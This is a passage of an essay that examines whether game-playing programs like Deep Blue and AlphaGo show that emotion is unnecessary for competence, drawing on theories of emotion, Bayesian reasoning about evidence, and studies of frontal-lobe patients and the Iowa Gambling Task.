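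The second reply explains how the biases become useful overall, but not how a person in an unfamiliar situation arrives at the right bias. Still, Ransom seems to go too far in concluding that emotions don't help at all with recognising a situation. A rough, possibly mistaken impression of danger can trigger fear, fear can direct where the person looks next, and what they see can correct the impression. Recognition could then begin before the emotion and continue alongside it, without either having to be complete before the other starts. The example of the soup in the beard shows that emotions respond to context, which is compatible with their also helping a person identify it.

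Ransom accepts that emotions probably help once the situation is clear, as one rule of thumb among many. Other things also narrow the options. Most people never consider taking a private helicopter to work, however much they might enjoy it, because they don't have one. People whose brain injuries appear to have cut their decisions off from emotion can still produce sensible solutions to moral and practical problems in the laboratory, where the problems are not their own.

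If this is right, it strengthens the argument from game-playing machines. The rules determine which situation a chess program is in, but emotions wouldn't have helped with that anyway. Ransom thinks emotions help narrow the options within a known situation, and a chess program has to do that itself.

### Moors and the case against a special function

The psychologist Agnes Moors doubts the assumption, shared by the theories so far, that emotion does something the rest of the mind does not. In *The Power of Goal-Directed Processes in the Causation of Emotional and Other Actions* (2017), Moors, Yannick Boddez and Jan De Houwer propose that goal-directed processes usually cause emotional behaviour too. On the standard view, by contrast, a frightening sight triggers flight more or less automatically, and deliberate pursuit of goals restrains it only later.

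In Moors's account, a person first detects a mismatch between their situation and one of their goals. They can then act to change the situation, change the goal, or reinterpret the situation so that the mismatch seems to go away. If they act, they choose the action with the best combination of value and chance of success. Someone facing an attacker, for example, runs or fights depending on which seems the better way to stay safe. This process can be fast and unconscious, and it also makes a person fetch an umbrella when it rains. People call an episode emotional when an especially important goal is at stake.

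If flight is an automatic response to a stimulus, frightened people should tend to flee even after learning that fleeing no longer helps, whereas if it is goal-directed, they should stop once they expect it to fail. Phobias look like evidence for the automatic view, since people avoid spiders that they know to be harmless. But avoidance also brings relief, so a defender of Moors can say that relief is their goal. This defence is plausible for phobias, but the theory would be hard to test if the same defence were available for every apparent counterexample.

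If Moors is right, emotion has no special function that a game could fail to test. A chess program already compares actions by their expected results, and its lack of emotion is just a lack of other goals that might be at stake. Something like emotion can occur in any task where an agent has goals of differing importance and events affect them. But chess still omits part of the process Moors describes, because a chess program cannot replace a goal that is out of reach with another, as a person can. On this theory, we should ask which parts of ordinary goal pursuit a game contains, without expecting to find a separate part for emotion.

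### Relevance realization

Other theorists think that picking out what is relevant is more basic than emotion. In *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012) called this process relevance realization and made it the central problem of the study of the mind. They thought there could be no general theory of what makes things relevant, because relevant things share no property across all situations. Instead, they described a mind that constantly balances opposed strategies, such as between concentrating on one thing and spreading its efforts, or between using what it knows and exploring further.

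Jaeger, Riedl, Vervaeke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that no algorithm can fully capture this process. The usual way to handle an unmanageable search is to use a heuristic, a rule of thumb that works well enough in situations of a certain kind. But to apply one, an agent needs a defined goal and a set of possible actions, and it has to recognise that its situation is of the right kind, so it must already have picked out the relevant features. Treating that selection as another search problem leads to an endless regress, because each new search needs its own limits, and setting them is another problem of the same sort.

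Jaeger and colleagues conclude that living things stop the regress in some way that is not computation. An organism, they argue, has goals of its own because it must continually maintain itself or die, and things are relevant to it to the extent that they help or threaten those goals. Even a bacterium distinguishes food from poison. An algorithm never meets the problem of relevance because it works in a small world whose contents a programmer has defined. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), Jaeger named chess and Go among the well-defined tasks at which machines excel, and argued that a small world has only one frame and therefore no frame problem.

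On this theory, a task requires relevance realization only if nobody has defined the problem for the agent beforehand and the agent has something of its own at stake. Closed games would then provide no evidence about relevance realization, and neither would any other success by a computer. The second consequence is a reason to be suspicious of the theory, because it rules out most of the evidence that might count against it.

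Jaeger and colleagues also conclude more than their argument supports. The argument gives good reason to think that nobody could list everything that might matter in every situation, but organisms have no such list either. A bacterium manages because it evolved receptors for certain chemicals, and these fixed mechanisms work without any theory of relevance. If selection over many generations can stop the regress for a bacterium, Jaeger and colleagues need to show why training could not stop it for a machine. They appeal to Gödel's proof that sufficiently rich consistent formal systems leave some truths unprovable, but an agent can be very good at noticing what matters without being able to prove every truth.

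Language models pose a more direct challenge. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees that organisms get their values from the need to maintain themselves and that language models have no goals of their own. He thinks any agent that tried to work everything out from a single goal would run into the frame problem. A 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms, far too many to compare. Yet language models give relevant answers. They have learned from human writing which continuations are plausible in a given context, and a mechanism called attention gives more weight to the earlier words that bear on the next one. Heylighen thinks they avoid the frame problem by absorbing human values along with human knowledge.

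Jaeger could reply that the models have only borrowed their sense of relevance from people who had something at stake. That may well be true, but a child also learns much of what to notice from other people and can still use it. The reply is stronger for situations no one has written about, where models have less to borrow. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that machines must fail there because nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. But a machine might find a new use for a screwdriver without such a list, as people do. We need experiments to find out whether machines do this well, because an argument about what algorithms are cannot settle it.

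### What matters in Go

Timothy Lillicrap, one of Vervaeke's co-authors on the 2012 paper, went on to work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Go shows that relevance can be a problem even in a small world. The rules determine what can matter: which of the board's 361 points are empty, black or white, whose turn it is, and a few facts about earlier positions and the score. A player doesn't have to discover that other things, such as the colour of the walls, are irrelevant. But players can place the first four stones in nearly 17 billion ways, and a player has to ignore almost all possible continuations without examining them.

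The rules give a player one kind of relevance, but the player must find another through search and experience. The ladder in Go, a pattern that beginners learn early, shows the difference. One player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it at every move. If the path is clear, the group is captured at the edge. If a friendly stone lies in the way, even in the opposite corner, the group may escape. Under the rules, any stone on the board might matter, but a player can see that this distant stone decides whether the group is captured only by following the chase or recognising the pattern. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned from the rules alone, came to understand ladders surprisingly late in its training.

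Jaeger's claim that a small world has no problem of relevance therefore holds only for the kind of relevance that rules can determine. Dennett's third robot would lose badly at Go because it would still be dismissing irrelevant moves when its time ran out. AlphaGo avoided this problem by learning which moves deserved attention. Evans gave emotion a similar role, and a person's liking for a move may partly fill it. AlphaGo's success is good evidence that a substitute can fill this role as well or better, at least where millions of practice games with a clear result are available.

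The rules of a closed game determine what can be relevant within it, but a human player must also notice when something outside the game matters more. If smoke drifts into the playing hall, fear helps the player do this. No one designed AlphaGo to detect smoke, and that ability would not have improved its play.

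## When a test exercises a function and when it leaves it untested

A program can win without an emotion either because something else in it does the emotion's work, or because the game never calls for that work. AlphaGo had a substitute for picking out promising moves, but never needed one for noticing smoke. Writing out the argument from games step by step shows where this difference matters:

1. Some programs play chess, Go and similar games better than any human.
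2. These programs have no emotions.
3. Playing these games well requires the work that emotions do for people.
4. Therefore, something other than emotion can do that work.

Nobody disputes premise 1. Premise 2 is about as safe for Deep Blue, whose programmers understood all of its code, but it depends on what counts as an emotion. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to build emotion into machines, lists AlphaGo among the systems that have none. It also suggests that more advanced AI may need emotion, in the sense of "a controlled internal drive and value-evaluation system", and AlphaGo's estimates of who is winning fit at least half of that description. Premise 2 fails under so broad a definition, but the claim that competence needs emotion also becomes uninteresting because, as Sloman pointed out, it is a truism that intelligent action needs emotion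 if the word covers all goals and preferences. The argument is therefore substantive only if "emotion" means a particular way of doing a job rather than the job itself.

Premise 2 is harder to judge for language models. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) looks for two functions of emotion in Anthropic's model Claude, which are interpreting a situation in context and reorganising its processing in response. It finds mixed evidence for both. This uncertainty does not affect an argument about Deep Blue and AlphaGo.

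The argument depends on Premise 3. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any human and has no emotions, but nobody treats this as a discovery about emotion. Someone who had to multiply ten thousand pairs of numbers by hand would need patience, because they would get bored and have other things to do. The calculator doesn't need patience because it doesn't get bored and has nothing else to do. Premise 3 could likewise mean that people rely on emotion when they play chess, or that any chess player, human or machine, must perform the functions that emotion serves. The argument needs the second claim, but Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that losing passion would cripple a rising player supports the first.

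Psychologists face a similar problem when they design tests of intelligence or personality. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies the idea to AI benchmarks, this depends partly on whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of what is being measured. A benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it should cover, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) argues that many benchmarks do not clearly establish that success requires the ability they are supposed to measure. The argument from games has the same gap unless someone can show that premise 3 is true.

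### Testing by removal

A test exercises a function if a system that lacked both the function and any substitute for it would do worse on the test.

The condition about substitutes is needed because a function can matter even when no particular part is needed to perform it. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, gives the example of his left kidney, which removes waste from his blood although the right one could do so alone. If a surgeon removed the left kidney and the blood stayed clean, that would not show that the body has no need to clean its blood. Cummins also describes the philosopher Carl Hempel's point that circulation does not strictly require a heart, since an artificial pump can keep blood moving. To show that the body needs circulation, one would have to stop the heart without substituting a pump.

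Yudkowsky and Soares note that modern chess programs use a neural network to evaluate positions quickly, and that they would play worse without it. These programs would also play much worse if they could look only one move ahead. Deep Blue had no such network, but it searched far enough ahead that the long-term consequences of a weak pawn formation affected its choice of move. Chess therefore exercises the ability to take long-term consequences into account, but a player can do this in more than one way.

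*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) shows that removing parts can also mislead. Jonas and Kording simulated a chip from an early games console, disabled its transistors one at a time, and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the rest stopped some games but not others. These transistors only help to carry out simple operations such as addition, so Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of them are specifically for Donkey Kong.

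The chip experiment shows that removing a part can reveal whether a game depends on it without revealing what the part does. It is safer to start with a job, such as dealing with interruptions, and ask whether the game requires it. For chess, the rules often give the answer. No comparably clean experiment exists for people, although brain injuries sometimes provide a rough version. A few games are also a poor sample, because a transistor that makes no difference to three of them may still be essential to a fourth.

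### Four possible outcomes

For any given function, program and game, there are four possibilities.

| Outcome | Example | What a win shows |
|---|---|---|
| The game does not call on the function | Nothing happens on a chessboard while a player thinks, so an interrupt system would not help | Nothing about the function |
| The designer supplied the result before play | Deep Blue's engineers decided that it should try to win at chess | Nothing about whether a machine could choose its own goals |
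| A substitute did the work during play | AlphaZero's network picked out moves worth examining | Something other than emotion can do this work in this game |
| The game calls on the function in reduced form | A StarCraft player must break off to meet an attack, but the rules limit what can attack | Something other than emotion can do the reduced work |

Chess doesn't test whether a program can choose its own goals, because the designer supplies the goal. Deep Blue needed an objective in order to prefer one move to another, but once a program has been told to win, it plays equally well whether or not it could have chosen that aim for itself. Ambition did contribute to Deep Blue's victory, but it was the engineers' ambition. According to *The Road to Wanting*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, the engineers wanted scientific fame, promotion and an advance in knowledge,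 while Deep Blue only "steered the chessboard".

A defender could reply that it hardly matters whether a machine could have found its goals itself, because designers can give any machine its goals. That reply is good where the designers can say in advance what the machine should aim at, but weaker for an open-ended agent, which may find that two of its aims conflict in a way nobody foresaw.

How well a game tests a function can also depend on the program playing it. AlphaZero's wins are better evidence than Deep Blue's that a machine can learn to judge positions, because Deep Blue got much of its judgement from chess experts. But AlphaZero chose from a list of legal moves, which is a much reduced version of the problem of noticing what matters in a room. A substitute for an emotion can therefore do everything a game requires but only a small part of what the emotion does for a person.

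### What a win does to the odds

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an agent needs emotion to cope with open-ended life. Call this claim *N*. They then learn that a program without emotion has won at some game, an event *W*. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

$$\frac{P(N\mid W)}{P(\text{not }N\mid W)} = \frac{P(W\mid N)}{P(W\mid \text{not }N)} \times \frac{P(N)}{P(\text{not }N)}$$

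If the game does not exercise the functions that emotion serves, the program is equally likely to win whether or not *N* is true. If that likelihood is 95 per cent, for example, the ratio of the two likelihoods is 1, so a person who gave *N* a 50 per cent chance before the win should still give it 50 per cent afterwards. A hundred more such wins would not change this, because the ratio for each is also 1.

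Now suppose the game exercises some of the functions that emotion serves. If open-ended life needs emotion, a program without it would probably be at some disadvantage in this game too, so perhaps a win was only 60 per cent likely if *N* is true, but still 95 per cent likely if it is false. The win changes the odds on *N* from 1:1 to 60:95, so belief in *N* falls from 50 per cent to about 39 per cent.

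Three such wins would bring it down to about 20 per cent if each were an independent test. AlphaZero's successes at chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) are not very independent, because the games have much the same closed structure. A program that can do without emotion in one can probably do without it in the others.

The figures are invented, and the 60 per cent is especially hard to estimate. Still, they show that one has to argue about how much less likely the win would have been if emotion were needed, since how impressive it was does not matter by itself.

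A loss would also have been evidence about *N* only in the game that exercises some of emotion's functions. In that game, a loss would have been 40 per cent likely if *N* is true and 5 per cent likely if it is false, so it would have raised belief in *N* from 50 to 89 per cent. In the other game, a loss would have been 5 per cent likely either way, and we would have been right to blame it on a bug or a weak search.

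### Severe tests

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has built a theory of evidence around a similar idea. According to *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), data support a claim only if they fit it and the test would very probably have given results that fit the claim less well if it were false. A claim that meets both conditions has passed a severe test. Mayo's blog post *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) describes a drug company whose trial finds no benefit. The company's analysts keep dividing the patients into new subgroups until the drug seems to help one of them. They would probably have found such a subgroup even if the drug were useless, so their result is not evidence that it works.

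Neither of the games above severely tests the claim that open-ended competence does not need emotion. Even in the more informative one, a program would win 60 per cent of the time if the claim were false. A severe test would be a task that an agent without emotion would very probably fail if emotion were needed. If the agent's chance of success were 5 per cent in that case and 95 per cent otherwise, a single success would reduce belief in the need for emotion from 50 to 5 per cent.

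But Mayo would not accept this calculation as a measure of severity. She objects to judging a test only by comparing how likely two hypotheses make the data, partly because both hypotheses may be wrong. Seeing a white swan is impossible if all swans are black and likely if 90 per cent are white. The comparison therefore favours the 90 per cent hypothesis as strongly as possible, but one swan hardly shows that the figure is 90 per cent rather than 30.

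The same thing can happen with chess. Deep Blue's victory is impossible if every difficult task requires emotion, and quite possible if none does. But the victory doesn't show that none does, because there are views in between, such as that only open-ended tasks require emotion. The probability example accounts for these views by comparing *N* with its negation, but someone still has to estimate how likely a win would be if *N* were true and if it were false.

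### Three conclusions of different strength

The weakest conclusion one might draw from games is that some hard tasks do not need emotion. Deep Blue is enough to prove this. As Sloman points out, a single case can establish that something is possible, as long as we describe the case correctly.

It also counts against some strong claims. Edge's *Caring Machines*, an essay in an online magazine, states that "making a decision requires emotion", because deciding means wanting one outcome more than another, and wanting is emotional. But a chess program with two equally good moves can avoid getting stuck by playing the first one on its list, without feeling a preference. The essay distinguishes decisions from problems that thinking alone can solve, so its defenders might classify a chess move as the solution to a problem. However, its examples of decisions include which colour of pen to use, and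 picking between two equally good moves is a similar choice.

A stronger conclusion is that other mechanisms can do what emotions do. Success in a game supports this only for the particular functions that the game exercises. AlphaGo's success, for example, is evidence that a system can pick out promising moves without emotions, but not that it can notice danger without them.

The strongest conclusion, that open-ended competence does not need emotion, is true only if every function that open-ended life requires has a substitute and the substitutes work together in one agent. Finding substitutes for some functions may make substitutes for the rest more plausible, but how much more depends on how similar the functions are.

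Yudkowsky and Soares make all three claims. Their example of an emotionless machine that does something hard is Deep Blue, and they make the claim about substitutes when they describe it as having "a different engine of cognition". They generalise to a mind that is "flexible, adaptive, resourceful, and creative" without being human and without feelings such as disgust or resentment. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* applies the idea to an AI that cures ageing. The AI would have to persist through setbacks, plan, and decide what to attend to, but it would not need a human-like feeling of determination, just as Deep Blue did not need a passion for chess.

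They doubt that any mind could match humanity's achievements without tenacity, and they do not say that a capable agent could manage without emotion's functions. Some of their arguments don't rely on games, such as the argument that evolution favoured animals that pursued outcomes flexibly. The comparison with Deep Blue illustrates how a machine could pursue a goal without feeling determined. It is much weaker evidence that a machine could keep to a long project when other things compete for its time, because nothing else competed for Deep Blue's time.

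Li and colleagues seem to disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares. They accept that narrow tasks don't need emotion, but think some regulated form of it is "likely indispensable" for autonomous, socially embedded AI with general abilities. By emotion, though, they mean a system of drives and evaluations, and Yudkowsky and Soares also think a capable agent must pursue outcomes, so much of this disagreement is about the word "emotion". A substantive disagreement would be about whether anything other than an emotion could do a particular job, such as forming lasting ties.

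### The opposite mistake

It would be just as wrong to infer that emotion is necessary because games have not shown otherwise. If a win is equally likely whether or not emotion is necessary, it supports neither view, and someone who began at 50 per cent should stay there.

Pessoa, in *Robot Cognition Requires Thinking and Feeling*, doubts that true intelligence can exist without emotion, and expressly excludes the kind that wins at chess or Go. The exclusion is fair, and it means that AlphaGo is not a counterexample, but it provides no evidence for his view. His reason is that emotion helps determine the personal significance of objects and actions. That may well be true of people, but it doesn't show that only emotion can do this, just as the heart's role in circulation doesn't show that only a heart can pump blood.

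We can sometimes infer a mechanism from the job it does. Cummins allows that if a plant photosynthesizes, we can infer that it contains chlorophyll, because our best explanation of photosynthesis requires it. The inference is good only if there is no rival explanation. The game programs show that other mechanisms can do some of emotion's jobs. For the remaining jobs, the fact that people use emotion doesn't by itself rule out alternatives.

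Another poor argument for necessity is that emotion and good judgement can fail together. In *Damasio's Error*, Sloman (2009) criticises the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio for arguing that intelligence requires emotion because damage to the brain's frontal lobes impairs both. Sloman compares this to a car with a damaged battery. The horn does not work and the engine will not start because both depend on the battery, but the car does not need a horn to start. Sloman grants that Damasio's conclusion could still be true, just as Mayo grants that a badly tested claim may be right.

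Progress on an untested function requires a task that exercises it. A chess program, for example, never has to manage its own energy supply. Li and colleagues describe experiments with iCub robots, which have battery sensors and move less and more cautiously as their power runs down. They do this because an empty battery would stop them from finishing their task, not because anyone programmed them to be anxious. A robot that ignored its battery would do worse, so this task exercises a function that chess leaves untested, whether one calls the result an emotion or a substitute for one.

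## Evidence from brain-injured patients and chess players

The closest thing to removing emotion from a person is probably an injury to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. The best-known modern patient goes by the initials EVR. When he was 35, an operation for a brain tumour left this area damaged on both sides. Schneider and Koenigs, in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, report that he was prudent and responsible before the operation. Afterwards he lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganised, his marriage ended, and he moved in with his parents. Against the advice of his family and friends, he put all his savings into a business with a man of doubtful reputation and went bankrupt.

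EVR also struggled with small decisions. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio, who first described him in 1985, reported that he could spend hours deciding where to eat (quoted in Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023, *Economic and social values in the brain*). He went through each restaurant's seating plan, menu and atmosphere, drove to each one to see how busy it was, and still could not choose.

Yet his scores were normal or better on almost every standard test of intelligence, language and attention. In the laboratory, he could also still draw on his knowledge of how people ought to behave (Saver and Damasio, 1991, *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient*).

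Tests of this kind resemble closed games in that the examiner sets the problem, knows what counts as a good answer and ends the session. At home, EVR had to decide for himself what to work on and when he had compared enough restaurants. His case is good evidence that someone can do well on closed tests and still be unable to run their own life, but it is harder to establish whether emotion is what he lost.

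### Somatic markers

Damasio thought it was, because EVR and similar patients also had trouble feeling and expressing emotion. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) explains how the two problems might be connected. When something happens to a person, their body reacts, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that kind of reaction. When the person later considers an option that would lead to a similar situation, the link brings the reaction back. Sometimes the body actually changes, but Damasio suspects that more often the brain only represents the change, as if it had happened. Either way, the reaction marks the option as good or bad, which is why he calls it a somatic (bodily) marker. A person may feel the marker as alarm or attraction, or it may influence the decision without their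 noticing.

Markers save time by letting people reject some options before weighing the rest. Without them, Damasio writes, the options "become virtually equalized", and the person has to reason about all of them. This fits the evenings EVR spent trying to choose a restaurant. Evans and de Sousa gave emotion a similar function, but Damasio also specifies where in the brain it happens.

Colombetti (2008) argues in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses* that the somatic marker hypothesis contains at least two hypotheses that make different predictions. EVR's symptoms also seem to reflect two different problems. His inability to choose a restaurant suggests that he had no preference, but his decision to invest everything with a disreputable partner suggests a strong preference and poor foresight.

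Damasio and his colleagues tested the patients' bodily reactions by measuring skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. The patients reacted normally to loud noises but, unlike healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the brain, did not react to pictures of mutilated bodies or social disasters. Damasio had predicted this difference, because he thinks simple stimuli such as noises take a route that bypasses the cortex.

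A loud noise is one of the main examples of an interruption in Simon's theory, and these patients still respond to it. They seem to have kept the simplest kind of interrupt, but they still made bad decisions. If Damasio is right, they lost something that had helped them narrow down their options.

However, Schneider and Koenigs report that patients often feel less guilt and embarrassment but more anger and frustration, so the injury does not simply remove emotion. Some patients also produce false memories without meaning to deceive, which the somatic marker hypothesis does not explain. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes an apparent contradiction in how these patients treat other people. In imaginary dilemmas, they are unusually willing to approve of pushing a man in front of a trolley to save several others, which suggests weak emotion. Yet in the ultimatum game,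 where a player who refuses an unfair share of some money gets nothing, they refuse more often than other people do, which suggests strong emotion. Because the injury changes so many things at once, it could have damaged emotion and judgement separately, so Sloman's comparison with the car battery still applies.

### Errands, plans and getting started

Another group of patients shows more clearly what closed tests can miss. Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, studied three people with injuries that involved the prefrontal cortex. All three did well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various tests designed to detect frontal lobe damage. Shallice and Burgess then gave them two tests that involved several fairly simple tasks over 15 to 30 minutes, and left them to divide the time. One,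 the multiple errands test, took place in a shopping centre. The patients were inefficient, broke rules and typically spent too long on one task.

Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They concluded that the patients formed intentions but failed to reactivate them after a delay when nothing in view reminded them. For example, nothing in a bakery would remind someone to buy a stamp next.

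A chess player rarely has this problem, because the board shows what is needed to choose the next move. A program can forget its earlier plans and still work out a good move from the current position. The errands test also has fixed aims and rules, but the patient has to notice without a prompt when it is time to move on to another task. Simon's queue of needs requires the same ability, because the agent has to return to the needs it has postponed.

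This evidence supports the claim that closed tests miss something more strongly than the claim that the missing thing is emotion. An ordinary computer can keep a list of unfinished tasks and check it every minute, and nobody would call that an emotion. Checking the list might substitute for an emotion if people remember their errands partly because they worry about them, but Shallice and Burgess's explanation does not depend on worry.

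Three patients are very few, and Burgess (2000), in *Strategy application disorder*, admits that good cases are rare. But he reports that studies of larger groups also found people who do well on traditional tests but struggle to manage several tasks at once. He links the problem to several frontal areas, some outside the area damaged in EVR. A later study that Schneider and Koenigs describe linked failure on the shopping errands specifically to ventromedial damage, so the two groups of patients may overlap.

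Planning tasks with no set method give similar results. In 1997, Vinod Goel, Jordan Grafman and their colleagues asked patients to help with a household's finances. According to Schneider and Koenigs, those with ventromedial damage had trouble finding workable solutions and a feasible plan for saving money. In another study, patients looking for an apartment took longer than healthy people and found fewer suitable ones. In a third, they thought of fewer good ways to deal with an angry friend at a party or a restaurant bill they could not pay.

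The last result is surprising, given how well EVR used his social knowledge in the laboratory. Perhaps he was unusual, or perhaps it is easier to recognise a sensible way to behave than to come up with one. If patients have trouble producing options as well as choosing among them, markers that sort the options can explain only part of their difficulty. A chess program never has to think up its options, because the rules determine a complete list of legal moves.

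Some patients have a more basic difficulty in that they hardly start anything. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* describes this condition, known as auto-activation deficit, in people with damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. They speak and move little of their own accord, lose interest in things they used to enjoy, and report that their minds are empty. According to *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*, they may stay in the same place all day without a word. But they can act for a while if someone prompts them, and some have no other cognitive problem.

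In chess, every move by the opponent prompts a reply, so a patient who acts only when prompted might play a normal game and then sit at the board until somebody spoke to them. Deep Blue was similar, since it calculated when its operators had set up a game and had nothing to start for itself. Winning at chess is therefore very weak evidence that a player, human or machine, can begin something without being asked.

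The role of emotion is again uncertain. These patients appear emotionally flat, but their inactivity could cause the flatness, or the injury could cause both. Some evidence suggests that the problem lies in turning wanting into action. Messimeris and colleagues report that people normally put more effort into a task when the reward is larger, and that damage to part of the basal ganglia abolishes this tendency. Ventromedial damage only weakens it.

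Game-playing can also survive when other activities do not. In *Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage*, Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues describe a patient, PG, who had massive damage to both frontal lobes after an infection. They saw her do only two things on her own initiative, eat and play games. This suggests that a game makes few of the demands she could not meet elsewhere, though it does not show that she played well.

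### The Iowa Gambling Task

The patients discussed so far did well when someone else defined the task and badly when they had to define or organise it themselves. The Iowa Gambling Task is an exception, because it is a closed game and patients with ventromedial damage lose at it.

Damasio and his colleagues designed the game because no laboratory test could detect what was wrong with patients like EVR. A player receives a loan of 2,000 dollars in play money, draws cards one at a time from any of four decks, and tries to make as much profit as possible. Every card brings a gain, and some also bring a penalty. The game stops after 100 cards, but the player does not know this. The following figures, in dollars, are for ten cards from each deck.

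| Deck | Gain per card | Number of penalties | Total penalties | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 | 1,250 | −250 |
| B | 100 | 1 | 1,250 | −250 |
| C | 50 | 5 | 250 | +250 |
| D | 50 | 1 | 250 | +250 |

Decks A and B have the larger gains but lose an average of 25 dollars a card, while C and D make 25 dollars a card. Damasio compared 44 healthy people with six patients. The healthy players tried all the decks and gradually came to prefer C and D, settling on them by about halfway through. The patients kept drawing mainly from A and B until they had lost the whole loan and had to borrow more.

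The healthy players also began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck. The patients did not, although they reacted normally when they lost money. Damasio takes the early reaction to be a somatic marker, a bodily warning that comes before the player can say what is wrong with the deck.

A very simple program can win this game. For each deck it keeps an estimate *v* of what a card is worth, and after drawing a card with net result *r* it updates the estimate:

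$$v_{\text{new}} = v_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - v_{\text{old}})$$

α determines how much the latest card counts. If α is 1/*n* for the *n*th card from a deck, *v* is the average of the cards drawn from that deck so far. Suppose the program starts by drawing ten cards from each deck. It breaks even over these 40 cards, and its estimates are then −25 for A and B and +25 for C and D. If it divides the other 60 cards equally between C and D, it makes 1,500 dollars. A player who drew all 100 cards from A and B would lose 2,500 dollars.

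The program needs only four running averages, not a body or anxiety. People find these averages hard to keep. Damasio reports that even healthy players with superior memory and intelligence, who tried to keep track of the penalties aloud, could not give the net result for each deck. A vague bad feeling about deck B may compensate for a person's inability to do the sums. If so, the gambling task exercises a function of emotion, but simple arithmetic can adequately replace emotion in this game, which would count in favour of Yudkowsky and Soares.

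### What the gambling task measures

However, researchers dispute whether healthy players win through emotion. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that players knew more than Damasio's group had realised. The group had asked players only what they knew and how they felt about the game. Maia and McClelland put these broad questions to 20 students and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire asking them to rate each deck and estimate its gains and losses.

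Both groups answered after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. Every time they were asked, most players in the questionnaire group could identify one of the best decks, judged by the cards drawn so far. They identified good decks more reliably than they chose them. Almost everyone who chose well could give figures that justified the choice. Maia and McClelland do not claim to have ruled out unconscious markers, but they see no need for them. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, reply that Maia and McClelland tested no patients and did not measure skin conductance.

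The skin measurements are ambiguous. In the original game, the bad decks have the largest swings between gains and losses. Maia and McClelland describe an experiment that reversed this, so that the good decks had the largest swings. Players then sweated more before drawing from the good decks, but still preferred them. The reaction may therefore reflect how much is at stake rather than whether the deck is bad. Damasio's group suggested that players in the new version were feeling pleasant anticipation. If so, sweating alone doesn't indicate whether to take a card or avoid it.

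The strongest criticism concerns the order of the cards. Deck B pays 100 dollars nine times in a row before its first penalty, so the bad decks look best at the beginning, and a successful player has to learn to prefer them and then change their mind. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, and patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. Earlier experiments had shown that such patients have trouble with reversals. They learn which of two choices is rewarded, but when the rewards are switched they keep making the old choice, sometimes while correctly reporting the change.

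An inability to act on a change explains the results better than missing markers alone. If the patients had only lacked markers, they should have failed with the rearranged cards too, since the decks still differed in the same way over the long run. This inability could also explain some of the patients' trouble in daily life, which tends to be greater in those who are worse at reversals.

The averaging program has a version of the same weakness. Suppose one deck pays 100 dollars a card for 50 cards and then loses 25 dollars a card, while another steadily pays 25. A program that weights all past cards equally would draw 75 losing cards before its average for the first deck fell to 25. If α were fixed at one-tenth, so that older cards gradually counted for less, the program would switch after nine. The plain average works in the gambling task only because the payoffs don't really change. An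 agent in a changing world also needs to know how quickly to forget, and no fixed rate is right for every kind of change.

Reviewers have become cautious about the task. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2005), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, found reasonable support for Damasio's view of which brain areas are involved, but little evidence that signals from the body cause people to choose well. They thought poor working memory, a willingness to take risks or apathy might explain poor performance on the task, and concluded that the hypothesis needed more support "to remain tenable". According to *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, defenders of the hypothesis answer that none of the criticisms is fatal and that other kinds of evidence support it.

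Later work has not settled the matter. Schneider and Koenigs cite a study of 344 patients in which failure at the gambling task was most strongly associated with ventromedial damage, but Messimeris and colleagues point out that people with other kinds of damage fail it too. Messimeris and colleagues find the most consistent evidence for a narrower claim, that the area helps people update what they expect a choice to be worth. In one experiment, for instance, patients kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, rejects the idea that decisions normally depend on feedback from the body.

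The patients' failure still shows that people with this kind of injury can do badly in closed games. The gambling task had a fixed objective and a fixed set of actions, but the patients failed because the payoffs were hidden and the first impression was misleading. Chess has neither feature to the same degree, since both players know the rules and a losing position never counts as a win. It is still unclear whether the function that the gambling task exercises belongs to emotion or to learning more generally.

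### What happens to chess players as they think

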